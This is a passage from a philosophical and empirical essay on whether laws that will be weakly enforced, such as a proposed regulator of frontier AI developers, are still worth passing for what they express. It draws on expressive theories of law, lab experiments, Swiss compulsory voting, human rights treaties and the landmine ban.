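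If your neighbours carelessly toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to pick them up, just as you would if the wind had knocked over their bin. But you also have a complaint about their disregard for you. Anderson and Pildes call this further wrong an expressive harm.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had made a related point about punishment in 1965. A parking ticket and a criminal fine may cost the same, but only the criminal fine condemns the person who pays it. Primoratz (1989), in *Punishment as Language*, lists four things that Feinberg thought a state could do only because punishment condemns: disavow a crime, refuse to acquiesce in it, vindicate the law that the criminal broke, and clear other suspects by blaming the culprit. Primoratz adds that Feinberg was analysing what punishment is and did not claim to justify it. Even if prison expresses condemnation, that does not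 explain why a state should express it by locking people up.

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to give such meanings a place in the theory of rational choice. An act has symbolic utility, in his terms, if it stands for something valuable and takes on some of that value. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed that a person deciding what to do should compare the options by

decision value = (a × causal utility) + (b × evidential utility) + (c × symbolic utility).

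Causal utility is the good the act is expected to bring about. Evidential utility is how good it would be to learn that one had done the act, and symbolic utility is the value of what the act stands for. The letters a, b and c are weights.

Nozick became famous for a libertarian theory that limited the state to little more than protecting people and their property. He later wrote that in this theory he had considered only the purpose of government and ignored its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* attributes this "real or apparent" change of mind to his idea of symbolic utility. His formula allows for symbolic value but doesn't show how large it is. One of his examples, which reads like a warning, is that people may keep supporting anti-drug measures after learning that they don't reduce drug use, because the measures symbolise reducing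 it.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler denies that what a law expresses has any basic moral importance. In *Expressive theories of law: a skeptical overview* (2000), he grants that officials should sometimes choose their words with great care. A utilitarian, for example, would tell an official to say something if saying it would satisfy people's preferences better than staying silent. But the words would then matter only as a means to satisfying those preferences.

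Adler also reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent supporter of expressive theories, had retreated. Sunstein once suggested that a society might insist on a law against discrimination for expressive reasons, without knowing whether it helped minorities. By 1996 he was more cautious. Some critics objected that emissions trading treats clean air as an ordinary good with a price, but he did not think this a good objection if trading could save billions of dollars and protect the environment equally well.

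Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, tests Adler's position with a story about a racist king named Rex. Rex stamps the official papers of Black and Jewish subjects in red, denounces them in proclamations and fines them for walking in the parks. Everyone else in the kingdom thinks he is an idiot. A private fund repays the fines and compensates the victims for any distress, and nobody's standing or self-respect suffers. Koppelman takes Adler's theory to imply that the victims then have no complaint against the king. Adler's list of everything that might make a legal decision right or wrong includes the satisfaction of preferences, other kinds of welfare, moral constraints such as rights, and specifically political principles, but not the meaning of the decision.

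Koppelman replies that the list omits recognition, which means acknowledging someone as a person who counts. Rousseau and Hegel thought the desire for recognition was fundamental to human life, and Koppelman reads both as holding that the state exists largely to satisfy that desire. His example is a story that Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the US Supreme Court, liked to tell. Tourists who had wandered into the justices' private lift mistook him for the operator and asked for the first floor. Marshall played along and enjoyed their confusion when they realised who he was. He apparently suffered no distress, but the tourists had still insulted him and had good reason to apologise.

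In 2000 Vermont gave same-sex couples the tangible benefits of marriage under the name "civil union". Koppelman asks readers who see nothing to complain about in this to imagine that Virginia had done the same for interracial couples before 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on their marriages. It is hard to believe that those couples would have had no grounds for complaint.

Koppelman admits that he describes Rousseau's and Hegel's views without defending them, so his reply shows that Adler's list has a gap but not that recognition fills it. Adler and his other critics were partly arguing about different things. In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler says he was attacking only the view that the linguistic meaning of an official act bears directly on whether the act is right. Anderson and Pildes care about attitudes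 that people can express without communicating, like the shoplifter's. Adler says he neither criticised nor endorsed theories about that kind of expression.

Adler's objection therefore does not defeat the second premise, at least for insults. The bill's supporters need a further argument, because the most convincing examples all involve a state demeaning people, and a parliament that has never considered AI has not insulted anybody. It may be wrong for a government to declare that some citizens are inferior even if declaring that it cares about everyone's safety has no comparable value.

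Silence can also express something, though. Anderson and Pildes observe that failing to acknowledge someone can be a rebuff when the situation calls for acknowledgement. A country that licenses aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants might hear evidence that an AI system could kill as many people as any of them. If it then leaves the system's makers alone because they are generous donors, the public could reasonably take offence. If it leaves them alone because legislators doubt the evidence, the public may think the decision foolish but has less reason to feel slighted.

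### Whether expected disobedience cancels the meaning

The prohibition of genocide is a strong example of a rule worth having even though the governments that made it expected people to break it. When the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, governments agreed to prevent and punish the crime. That agreement would have been pointless if they had thought genocide would never happen again. It did happen again, in Rwanda in 1994 and at Srebrenica in 1995, but hardly anyone concludes that states should have left it lawful because the perpetrators would not obey.

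International courts have used the convention's definition to convict people, and our approval may depend on that, so the example alone doesn't show that there is value in what the rule expresses. But even if the prohibition had never deterred a killer or led to a trial, most people would probably still think it better than a body of law under which a government could murder part of its own population and owe nobody an explanation. If that judgement is right, the rule keeps its meaning when perpetrators disobey it, because it condemns their conduct whether or not they agree with it.

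A law can also express something harmful, even when it is rarely enforced. Many American states kept laws against sodomy but almost never enforced them, although everyone knew that people broke them. The philosopher Richard Mohr, whom Koppelman cites, considered these unenforced laws the chief systematic way in which society expressed contempt for gay people. The laws also had practical effects, since some courts cited them when denying gay parents custody of their children. Any assessment that counts a law's message as a benefit therefore has to allow for messages that do harm.

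These laws demeaned people even without enforcement, but a state cannot express concern for a group merely by leaving a protective law in force if it does nothing when someone breaks it. Anderson and Pildes give the example of a father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her. Whatever he tells her, he does not love her, because loving someone partly consists in responding to her needs.

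Feinberg thought that a law people mostly break begins to lose its character as law unless the state reaffirms it by punishing offenders. But governments fail to punish for many reasons, and Anderson and Pildes hold that the attitude an act expresses depends on the reason for it. If they are right, a state that fails to punish a known breach does not necessarily declare that the victims do not count. Someone who stays away from her mother's hospital bed to avoid infecting her shows concern, while someone who stays away because hospitals are unpleasant shows callousness.

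A prosecutor who drops a case because the evidence is weak does not slight the victim, and usually neither does one who drops it because more serious cases are waiting. But a prosecutor who pursues killings of white people and neglects equally provable killings of Black people declares that some victims count for less, whether or not he would admit it. The pattern may show this more clearly than any single case. Similarly, a regulator that ignored one late report from an AI developer would express very little. But if it repeatedly learned that developers had hidden dangerous test results and did nothing because they were important employers, it would be treating the public's safety as less important than the developers' goodwill.

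The killers' disobedience in Rwanda did not cancel what governments had declared in the 1948 Genocide Convention, but those governments came much closer to cancelling it by failing to act. While the killing went on, American officials avoided calling it genocide, partly because they feared that the word would oblige them to intervene. The prohibition evidently still meant something, or the word would not have worried them. But by avoiding the word, they showed how little weight they gave the victims.

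The third premise is therefore true when lawmakers expect only disobedience, but often false when they also expect officials to be indifferent to it. A parliament can expect some developers to cheat and still pass a law that takes the public's safety seriously, provided it intends to respond to the cheating. If it expects the regulator to ignore the cheating, there is much less reason to pass the law for what it expresses.

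### Laws passed so that a government seems to act

Legislatures sometimes pass laws with little concern for whether anyone can carry them out. In 1970 the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for hazardous air pollutants that protected health with "an ample margin of safety". For pollutants with no known safe level, the agency feared that the requirement would force it to close whole industries, and over the next twenty years it regulated only seven substances. In a 1990 article, "The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation", the legal scholar John Dwyer argued that such laws let legislators take credit for a noble principle and leave an agency to take the blame when it cannot apply that principle.

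If legislators' private intentions do not determine a law's meaning, their insincerity alone cannot deprive these laws of expressive value. Suppose most members of parliament vote for the AI regulator only to win an election, but they give it inspectors, a budget and the power to obtain documents. They have created an institution that treats the public's safety as a reason to act, much as the neighbours' association treated the disliked resident as a friend. Conversely, members who care deeply about safety might pass a law with no one to administer it. They would resemble the teenagers in another of Anderson and Pildes' examples, who sound a car horn late at night to call a friend. The teenagers mean the neighbours no harm, but they show a lack of consideration by not thinking about them.

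A better test of whether a law is a sham is therefore whether its design makes sense as an attempt to achieve its stated aim. A law that sets an impossible standard, funds no inspections and contains no deadline makes more sense as an attempt to look busy. Such a law can also do harm by leaving the public thinking that someone has dealt with the danger.

Legislators can later improve a law that began badly. In 1990 Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act's provision on hazardous pollutants, listed 189 of them, and told the EPA to base its first round of standards on the best results that existing plants achieved. The 1970 law had at least made the problem a federal responsibility. But this benefit depends on later legislation, so lawmakers who count on it are relying on their successors to take the problem more seriously than they did.

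### Whether a resolution would do as well

Even if a law's message has value, that may not justify building an agency. Parliament could pass a resolution condemning reckless AI development in an afternoon, at almost no cost, and it might express the same message.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a regulator costs 2 to run and would prevent harm worth 10 if everyone obeyed. If it achieves only 15 per cent of that benefit, it prevents harm worth 1.5 and makes a loss of 0.5. Now suppose that what it expresses is worth 0.6, which turns the loss into a gain of 0.1. That makes the regulator better than nothing. But if a free resolution would have expressive value of 0.4, the resolution is the better choice. The regulator has to be justified by the value it adds to the resolution, and it adds only 0.2, which does not cover the loss. (Nobody can measure expressive value this precisely, but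 the comparison does not depend on the exact figures.)

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham raised a similar problem about punishment. He wrote that if hanging a man in effigy frightened the public as much as hanging him in person, it would be folly or cruelty to hang the man. Bentham was concerned with deterrence, but Primoratz applies the point to three writers who valued punishment for what it expresses. James Fitzjames Stephen thought it satisfied the public's hatred of criminals, Émile Durkheim thought it reinforced shared moral feelings, and A. C. Ewing thought it taught people how wrong crime is. In all three theories, the main benefit comes from the public's belief that the state has punished someone, so a convincing fake punishment would produce the same benefit.

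The same reasoning would justify a fake regulator. If the institution's purpose is to reassure people or teach them that safety matters, parliament could rent an office, appoint a respected chair and save the cost of inspections. In *How to Say Things with Walls*, Skillen (1980) complains that writers on punishment shift between describing it as an outlet for public feeling and as a symbol of that feeling, almost an arbitrary code. If punishment were only an arbitrary code, a cheaper symbol would always be available. Supporters of the bill have to explain why the declaration that safety matters would be less true, and not merely less convincing, without the institution.

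To explain this, Anderson and Pildes imagine a judge who tells a vicious criminal that his act was horrific and that the state condemns him for it, and then lets him go. The public would conclude that the judge did not mean it. Some attitudes require action, as the father's love did, and a parliament that calls AI a grave danger but spends nothing on it has not treated it as one. On this view, bearing reasonable costs to protect people is part of being concerned about them, so the cost of a regulator is part of parliament's concern as well as evidence of it.

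Nozick points out in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* that announcing a principle strengthens the commitment to it, because breaking it then has worse consequences than the same act would have had with no principle in place. He mentions governments that borrow money and promise not to let inflation erode the debt. Once people have lent, the government has a reason to break its promise. Lenders know this, so the government hands control of the currency to an agency that follows rules and does not answer to the legislature. A resolution about AI is like the bare promise, because Parliament can forget it next week. An independent regulator with a fixed mandate would make it harder to forget.

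This reply has a limit, because spending money is not enough to express concern. A parliament that publicly burned the regulator's budget would lose just as much money without showing concern for anyone. If parliament knew that spending the money on hospitals would save more lives, choosing the regulator for its symbolism would suggest that it cared more about appearances than about the people it claimed to protect. Anderson and Pildes' theory supports this objection, since they deny that people should make expression their goal and hold that we express benevolence by trying to help others, not by trying to appear benevolent. Nozick similarly notes that he would not be much reassured by someone who held a principle only because holding it was reassuring.

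A law expresses concern for the public only if it is a reasonable attempt to protect them, so a parliament can't easily get this expressive value by passing a law just to show concern. That makes expressive value a poor substitute for effectiveness. But expressive value can still decide a close case, or justify a serious attempt with a low chance of success when there is no better use for the money.

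Another reply to the substitution objection is that a resolution can call an act wrong, but only a legal rule can define the wrong, impose a duty and determine who may demand an answer. In 1946 the General Assembly passed a resolution affirming that genocide was a crime under international law. The Genocide Convention, adopted two years later, defined the crime, required its parties to pass laws against it and allowed them to bring disputes to the International Court of Justice. In 2019 The Gambia used that provision to bring a case against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no special injury, but the court held in 2022 that any party to the convention could demand that another answer for a breach.

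This reply does not depend on the offender's obedience. A government that ignores the convention still owes an answer it would not have owed under the resolution, and its victims have a legal complaint as well as a moral one. Anderson and Pildes say that legal communications can change people's status directly, and having a recognised complaint is one such status.

Adler could respond that this value comes from people's rights, not from what the law expresses. He may be right, but parliament hardly needs to settle the point as long as it does not count the same benefit twice, once as a right and again as a message.

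The reply also supports making a law more clearly than it supports building an agency. The Genocide Convention created no inspectorate, and for many wrongs it is enough to let the victims sue. But an AI developer that skips a safety test may expose millions of people to a small risk without their knowledge. None of them has yet suffered an injury to sue over, and the evidence is inside the company. Demanding an answer before a disaster probably requires a public body with the power to see the company's records. That body could be quite small, and the less it cost, the less expressive value it would need to be worth having despite the harm it failed to prevent.

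## Whether declaring a rule changes behaviour without much enforcement

Passing the AI law might also change what developers do where no inspector looks. Supporters could then count the change as an ordinary benefit, without arguing about the worth of the law's message. Researchers have looked for such expressive effects in laboratories, elections and treaties. They have also proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about where a weakly enforced law will work.

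### How a declaration could change conduct

Some rules work because people want to fit in with what others are doing. The legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, imagines drivers who have no custom about which side of the road to use. If the government announces "drive on the right", each driver expects the others to keep right, and so keeps right to avoid a crash. The announcement has become a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for everyone to expect it. (The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea, asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York if they had not arranged it. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.)

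McAdams thinks a law can change behaviour without much enforcement even when people disagree about the best outcome. Suppose a smoker and a non-smoker are in a waiting room. Each wants to get their way, but both would rather give in than have a row. If the law bans smoking there, the non-smoker is more likely to object and the smoker is more likely to expect an objection, so the smoker doesn't light up.

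If this explanation is right, declaring a rule without much enforcement won't change behaviour when one side has little to lose from a fight, or gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do. An announcement may therefore be enough for developers who each prefer to comply if the others do (an assurance problem), but not for developers who gain by breaking the rule either way (a prisoner's dilemma).

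McAdams also argues that a ban can work through people's desire for approval. Legislators usually have some idea of what the public thinks, so a new ban is evidence that more people object to the conduct than was previously thought. Anyone who wants their approval then has a reason to stop. The effect should be small if public opinion was already obvious, or if people believe lobbyists wrote the law.

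Cass Sunstein argued in "On the Expressive Function of Law" (1996) that a law can alter social norms. Many people may dislike a custom but follow it because they would look odd if they stopped. A law gives them an excuse to stop, and each person who does makes it easier for the next. The change may therefore start slowly and then speed up. But new laws can fail to have this expressive effect when norms resist change, as Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim model in "Inexpressive Law" (2010).

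The legal scholar Robert Cooter proposed that people sometimes internalize a law, so that they feel guilty about breaking it even when nobody knows. This can be in their interest, because being honest is often the easiest way to be known as honest. If he is right, people who have internalized a law should obey it in private, and should keep obeying it for a while after it is repealed. They should be unlikely to internalize a law that conflicts with what they already think is right.

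A law also gives critics a standard to cite. An engineer who thinks her company's tests are inadequate can point to the statute as well as her own opinion. A journalist can report a breach, and a judge may treat the standard as a measure of reasonable care. This is close to enforcement, since critics and courts penalise the company, but the regulator does not have to act. It works only if these people can find out about the breach and can complain without losing too much.

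### Experiments with obligations and suggestions

These effects are very hard to separate from the fear of punishment in field studies. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* gives this difficulty as one reason social scientists have neglected focal points. The two are easier to separate in laboratory experiments.

In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) gave each of 108 Italian students 20 tokens to keep or put into a pool shared by a group of six. Each token in the pool paid 0.3 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.8 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.3. The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. Each student had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked. Those checked lost 1.2 tokens for every token they were below the minimum and gained 1.2 for every token above it.

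On average the checks added only 0.1 tokens to the return on each token contributed, so a student still lost 0.6 by giving one. A purely selfish student would therefore have given nothing, whatever the minimum. Students actually gave an average of 8.30 tokens when the minimum was 0, 9.36 when it was 4 and 15.05 when it was 16. The difference between 0 and 4 could easily have been chance. A requirement well below what people already gave had little effect, much like a generous whaling quota.

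Students in the high-minimum sessions expected the others in their group to give 14.67 tokens on average, compared with about 9 in the other sessions. That fits the focal-point theory, because many people will contribute if they think others will. But Galbiati and Vertova also asked how much each student would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Averaged over all of these, the answers were 7.81, 10.31 and 12.62 tokens for minimums of 0, 4 and 16. So even with other people's contributions held fixed, a higher minimum made students more willing to give.

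Perhaps the students took the number 16 as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. The small penalties and rewards also gave the rule some enforcement, although a later experiment by the same economists (2014) found that a non-binding request for a minimum contribution raised giving too. But the effect may not last. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) had people play repeatedly. Contributions declined, and the obligation changed how fast they fell but could not sustain them. Raising the minimum produced only a temporary recovery.

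Everyone in the pool experiment gains if all obey, but legal disputes often have a loser. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, designed a game to reflect this. Two players each choose whether to insist or yield. If both yield, each earns $1. If only one insists, that player earns $2 and the other earns nothing. If both insist, each loses $1. Yielding pays better only for a player who thinks the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to insist.

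Eight groups of 10 to 14 people played about nine rounds of a game, with a new opponent each time. In some groups the experimenter first spun a spinner that pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. Everyone could see that the result was random, and the instructions said they could ignore it. Players still tended to follow the spinner, even when it assigned them the losing role. A suggestion from a fellow participant also worked, but it worked significantly better than the spinner only if the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit.

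Because the spinner had no authority or moral content, its influence is good evidence that a signal alone can settle a dispute when both sides fear a clash, but it is no evidence that a signal can persuade someone to give up a gain they could easily take.

Other experiments suggest that a rule's effect depends on how it was adopted. McAdams and Nadler describe a study by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld in which players in groups of three decided whether to contribute to a common fund. A fine too small to make contributing worthwhile had no apparent effect when the experimenters imposed it. When the players voted for the same fine, they contributed three times as much. Voting for the fine probably signalled that a player meant to contribute, since nobody who planned to withhold would want to pay it.

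Hermstrüwer and Khesali (2025), in *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law*, tested whether voting on a rule changes behaviour when breaking it carries no penalty. They paired 480 people, gave everyone 10 points, and let the winner of a counting task take as many points as they liked from the loser. Before learning who had won, some participants voted on whether winners were entitled to take what they deserved. Winners took an average of 5.78 points when there was no vote, 6.18 when the result of the vote was kept secret, and 4.67 when it was public. Even if voting had no effect, a difference as large as the one between no vote and a public vote would appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is weak.

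The public result mainly influenced people who would have taken little anyway. It had no detectable effect on those inclined to take the most, and this second finding matters more to a parliament worried about a reckless developer.

### Duties to vote with little or no penalty

The most cited test outside the laboratory is the economist Patricia Funk's study of Swiss elections, *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (2004). In 1951 five cantons fined people for not voting, usually one franc, worth less than a dollar when she wrote. Four later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine. Using turnout in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, Funk estimated that abolition lowered turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on whether she gave larger cantons more weight.

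Probably few people had been voting to avoid a one-franc fine. When cantons introduced postal voting, which saved everybody a trip to the polling station, turnout did not rise. Funk infers that people had responded more to the duty to vote than to the fine.

But the drop varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau, by 5 to 11 in Thurgau and St. Gallen, and by almost nothing in Zurich. When Funk left out Aargau and gave larger cantons more weight, the average effect shrank to about 3 points and could have been due to chance. In St. Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before the law changed. When she allowed for a separate long-term trend in each canton, only Aargau still showed a clear fall of the expected kind, although four law changes provided too little data to conclude much from this check.

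Aargau abolished the duty to vote while turnout was still about 80 per cent, whereas turnout in the other three cantons had already fallen to between 40 and 50 per cent. Repeal may therefore reduce compliance most when a rule is still widely obeyed. Zurich had also raised its fine from 1 franc to 10, and Funk suggests that some citizens began to see the fine as a price for staying at home, though she admits that the evidence for this is speculative.

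The fall in turnout in Aargau is hard to explain with Cooter's theory. If citizens had internalised the duty to vote, many should have kept voting after it ended. They may instead have voted because they thought their neighbours expected it, in which case repeal removed the expectation. Hermstrüwer and Khesali mention similar evidence that people who had changed their behaviour in response to COVID-19 rules went back to their old habits once governments lifted the rules.

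Funk studied the removal of a duty to vote. That is not quite the reverse of creating one, because a repeal can itself suggest that the duty no longer matters. Two other cantons introduced duties to vote in the 1920s. Vaud fined non-voters 2 francs, which was more than a metalworker's average hourly wage at the time, and turnout rose. Ticino set no penalty, and turnout there did not respond.

A newer case is more encouraging. The Indian state of Karnataka made voting in village elections compulsory in 2015, with no penalty for not voting. According to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*, the political scientists Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan estimate that the law raised turnout by 6.5 to 14 percentage points.

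Singh's comparison of countries gives a similar figure. The University of Georgia's *Enforcement key to mandatory voting* reports that compulsory voting raises turnout by 8 to 10 points without sanctions and by nearly 20 with a credible threat of them. The size of the penalty made no detectable difference. Countries with an unenforced duty kept turnout higher, but it still declined over the years. On this evidence, declaring a rule achieves perhaps half as much as enforcing it, at least for an act that takes most people an hour or so every few years.

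### Human rights treaties

Torturing prisoners or jailing opponents may help a government stay in power, so a government gives up more by obeying a ban on these practices than a citizen does by obeying a duty to vote. The United Nations committees that monitor human rights treaties can criticise a government but not punish it. Other governments seldom retaliate, because they lose little when a state abuses its own people.

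In "Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?" (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she allowed for other differences, such as wealth and democracy, countries that had ratified often had no better records than similar countries that had not, and sometimes had worse ones.

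Hathaway's explanation is that a government gets credit for the commitment to human rights it expresses by ratifying a treaty. If nobody checks what the government does afterwards, that credit may relieve the pressure to improve. She recommended stronger monitoring and did not conclude that countries should abandon the treaties.

Her comparison could mislead because states choose whether to join. Suppose a treaty reduces abuse in every country that ratifies it to 10 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. If governments whose abuses are rising by 20 per cent ratify to quieten their critics, and governments with steady records stay out, abuse will rise by 8 per cent among members and stay the same elsewhere, so the treaty will look harmful although it has helped. A useless treaty could also look effective if governments join because they are already reforming.

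Many democracies ratify treaties that they already obey. But the political scientist James Vreeland reported in 2008 that dictatorships with several political parties tended to practise more torture than other dictatorships, and were also more likely to join the Convention against Torture. A dictator who allows opposition parties has more opponents to repress and faces more demands to sign. Researchers can adjust for wealth and type of government, but they can't directly measure a ruler's reason for signing.

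Beth Simmons, another political scientist, tried to deal with this in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She first modelled why governments ratify, using influences such as how many neighbouring countries had joined and how difficult a country's constitution made ratification. These should affect whether a state joins but not directly how much it tortures. She then estimated the effect of ratification itself, and found improvements mainly in countries that were neither settled democracies nor settled dictatorships.

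Simmons attributes this to how people inside a country can use a treaty. It can put an issue on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers something to argue in court, and make protesters more confident that they have a right to what they demand. People in a settled democracy have less left to win, while those in a harsh dictatorship have no independent court to go to and may be arrested for protesting.

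A treaty can be used against the leaders who signed it long after they expected it to matter. Augusto Pinochet probably thought the Convention against Torture harmless when his military government ratified it for Chile in 1988. British police arrested him in London ten years later at Spain's request, and in 1999 Britain's highest court relied on the convention in ruling that he had no immunity from charges of torture committed after it bound all three countries. The British government sent him home on grounds of ill health, so he never stood trial in Spain.

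Later studies have not settled the dispute. Daniel Hill (2010) compared countries that had been similarly likely to ratify. He found that countries had better practices after joining the convention on discrimination against women, but worse ones after joining the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights. Yonatan Lupu (2013), who estimated governments' attitudes from their wider record of joining treaties, also found gains for women but no significant effect from the other two treaties.

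Christopher Fariss (2014) challenged the data that most of this research used. Organisations such as Amnesty International have become better at finding abuses and count more acts as abuse, so a country can improve while its score stays the same. After correcting for the changing standard, he found that respect for human rights had risen over time and that members of the torture convention had better records. His findings are a serious problem for Hathaway's most pessimistic results, although they do not show that the convention caused the improvement.

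The case that declaring a rule changes behaviour is therefore strongest for women's rights, and the question is still open for torture. Lawyers and campaigners can easily see when a law bars women from a job, but torture happens in places that outsiders can't enter.

### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It sets no penalties, and several of the largest military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, never joined. The treaty would have looked hopeless at its signing to anyone who judged it only by whether the major users of mines would obey it.

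Members of the mine ban treaty did a good deal to comply, destroying more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The annual *Landmine Monitor*, produced by campaigners for the ban, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Mine clearance and the end of several wars contributed to the fall. By 2016 the figure was above 8,000 again because of wars in countries such as Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, where armed groups never bound by any treaty laid many improvised mines.

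Some states that had refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty also changed their conduct. The United States has not used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 it pledged not to use them outside the Korean peninsula, a policy it dropped in 2020 and restored in 2022. India, China and other non-members announced full or partial halts to exports, and open trade between governments almost disappeared.

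In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines changed how even non-members judged and used them. But the United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign against mines probably influenced both the American decision and the treaty. American forces also had other weapons to use instead. Most of their allies had joined the treaty, however, and their obligations under it would have made mines awkward to use in a joint operation. The treaty could therefore make mines less attractive even to a country that had never accepted it.

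Non-members with more to gain from mines, or less to fear from criticism, behaved differently. Myanmar's army kept laying them, and Russia has used them on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. In late 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member that had promised not to acquire them.

The treaty then began to lose members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and thought mines would help them resist one. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal.

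At least some of these countries had made sacrifices to obey the treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012. But it gave them up when its government thought a land invasion unlikely, and it left the treaty when that judgement changed. The stigma discouraged governments from using mines, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would accept the stigma.

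The five also left openly and gave the six months' notice the treaty required, although they could have stayed in and laid mines secretly. A rule with no penalties can thus affect how governments leave it, and the notice gives other countries time to respond. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The effect of the departures on the ban elsewhere is harder to predict, but each withdrawal makes the next one easier if the stigma depends on how many respectable countries share it.

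### What carries over to a few companies

Habit and conscience should do less to keep frontier AI developers obedient than they do for individuals. Swiss voters in Aargau may have gone to the polls partly out of habit, but most developers' safety practices are only a few years old and change with each new model. Companies also pass large decisions through lawyers and finance staff whose job is to compare costs. Their engineers may feel bound by a law they respect, but the company can overrule or replace them.

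Reputation should influence five famous developers more than it influences 10,000 factories, because a breach by one of the developers is news around the world, while hardly anyone hears about a breach by one factory. The developers need customers, investors, the goodwill of governments, and researchers who could easily find work with a rival. If a law made careless testing look disgraceful, an offender could lose much of this support even without a fine.

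That pressure depends on what outsiders can see. Anyone can tell whether a company has published a safety policy, but its test results are usually on its own computers, where the public can't see them. Hathaway's account of ratification therefore applies to companies too. A developer that signs a code of conduct may get credit for signing and feel less pressure to comply. Developers that volunteer for a code also differ from those that refuse, so comparing their safety records would be as misleading as a simple comparison of states inside and outside a treaty.

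Simmons's findings suggest looking at who could use the law. An AI developer has employees who understand the tests, and in a democracy, courts and newspapers would take an interest in what they know. A legal standard gives these people stronger grounds for challenging the company, provided it can't silence them. The standard would achieve less in a country where the developer is close to an authoritarian government.

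Five companies also need a focal point less than millions of drivers do, because their managers can talk to one another. But competition law may make them nervous about agreeing privately to delay a product, so a public standard would still be useful.

The largest difference is in the stakes. The Italian students earned about 14 euros each, and a voter gives up part of a Sunday, while a developer that delays a model by three months may lose hundreds of millions. The landmine ban is a closer comparison, and the countries that felt safe complied with it best. Developers might likewise follow a weakly enforced rule while they are comfortably ahead, then abandon it when a competitor seems about to overtake them, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. Parliament could reasonably expect a rule with little enforcement to encourage cheap and visible steps, such as publishing test results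 in a common format, but it has much less reason to expect such a rule to make a company hold back a valuable model.

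## Unfairness to those who obey, false assurance and loss of respect for law

A law could make AI developers somewhat safer and still do harm in other ways. Companies that obey it may lose business to companies that don't. If officials ignore violations, people may lose respect for law in general. And if every developer files the right documents, the public may believe a danger is under control when it isn't.

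### Fair play

Companies that obey can appeal to the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 and Rawls later developed. Under this principle, people who restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint scheme are entitled to the same restraint from others who benefit from it. Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, explains that for Rawls, people owe this restraint only if the scheme is just and they have accepted its benefits voluntarily.

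Nozick thought the principle of fairness could impose obligations that people never agreed to. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling jokes. Even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, Nozick thought, you don't owe them a day when your turn comes. An AI developer that skips its safety tests has less of an excuse than the listener, since it chooses to sell to customers whose trust in AI models comes partly from tests its rivals have paid for.

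The cheating developer therefore wrongs the others. Whether parliament wrongs them too, by passing a law it expects the cheat to break, depends on how they would have fared without it. Suppose a careful developer already spends 8 a year on safety tests and a reckless rival spends nothing. The law requires tests that cost 10. The careful developer obeys, while the rival cheats and faces an expected fine of 3. The careful developer's disadvantage was 8 before the law and is 7 afterwards, so competition has become slightly fairer even though the rival still breaks the rules. With an expected fine of only 1, the disadvantage would have grown to 9. (Displacement could add to it, if customers move to the cheat.)

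### Whether other people's failures enlarge one's share

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argued that when some people fail to do their share of helping those in need, the shares of the others do not increase. Suppose ten people together ought to give €1,000 to a famine fund, which is €100 each, and four give nothing. On Murphy's view, each of the other six still owes €100, not €167. It would be good if they gave more, but they are not morally required to.

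Moen finds the same limit in Rawls. On this reading, each person's fair share is what they would have to contribute if everyone complied, and institutions may not demand more than that when others stop contributing. Moen notes that other philosophers disagree. Stemplowska thinks justice can require people to take up the slack, while Valentini thinks justice never requires this but a separate duty of beneficence sometimes does.

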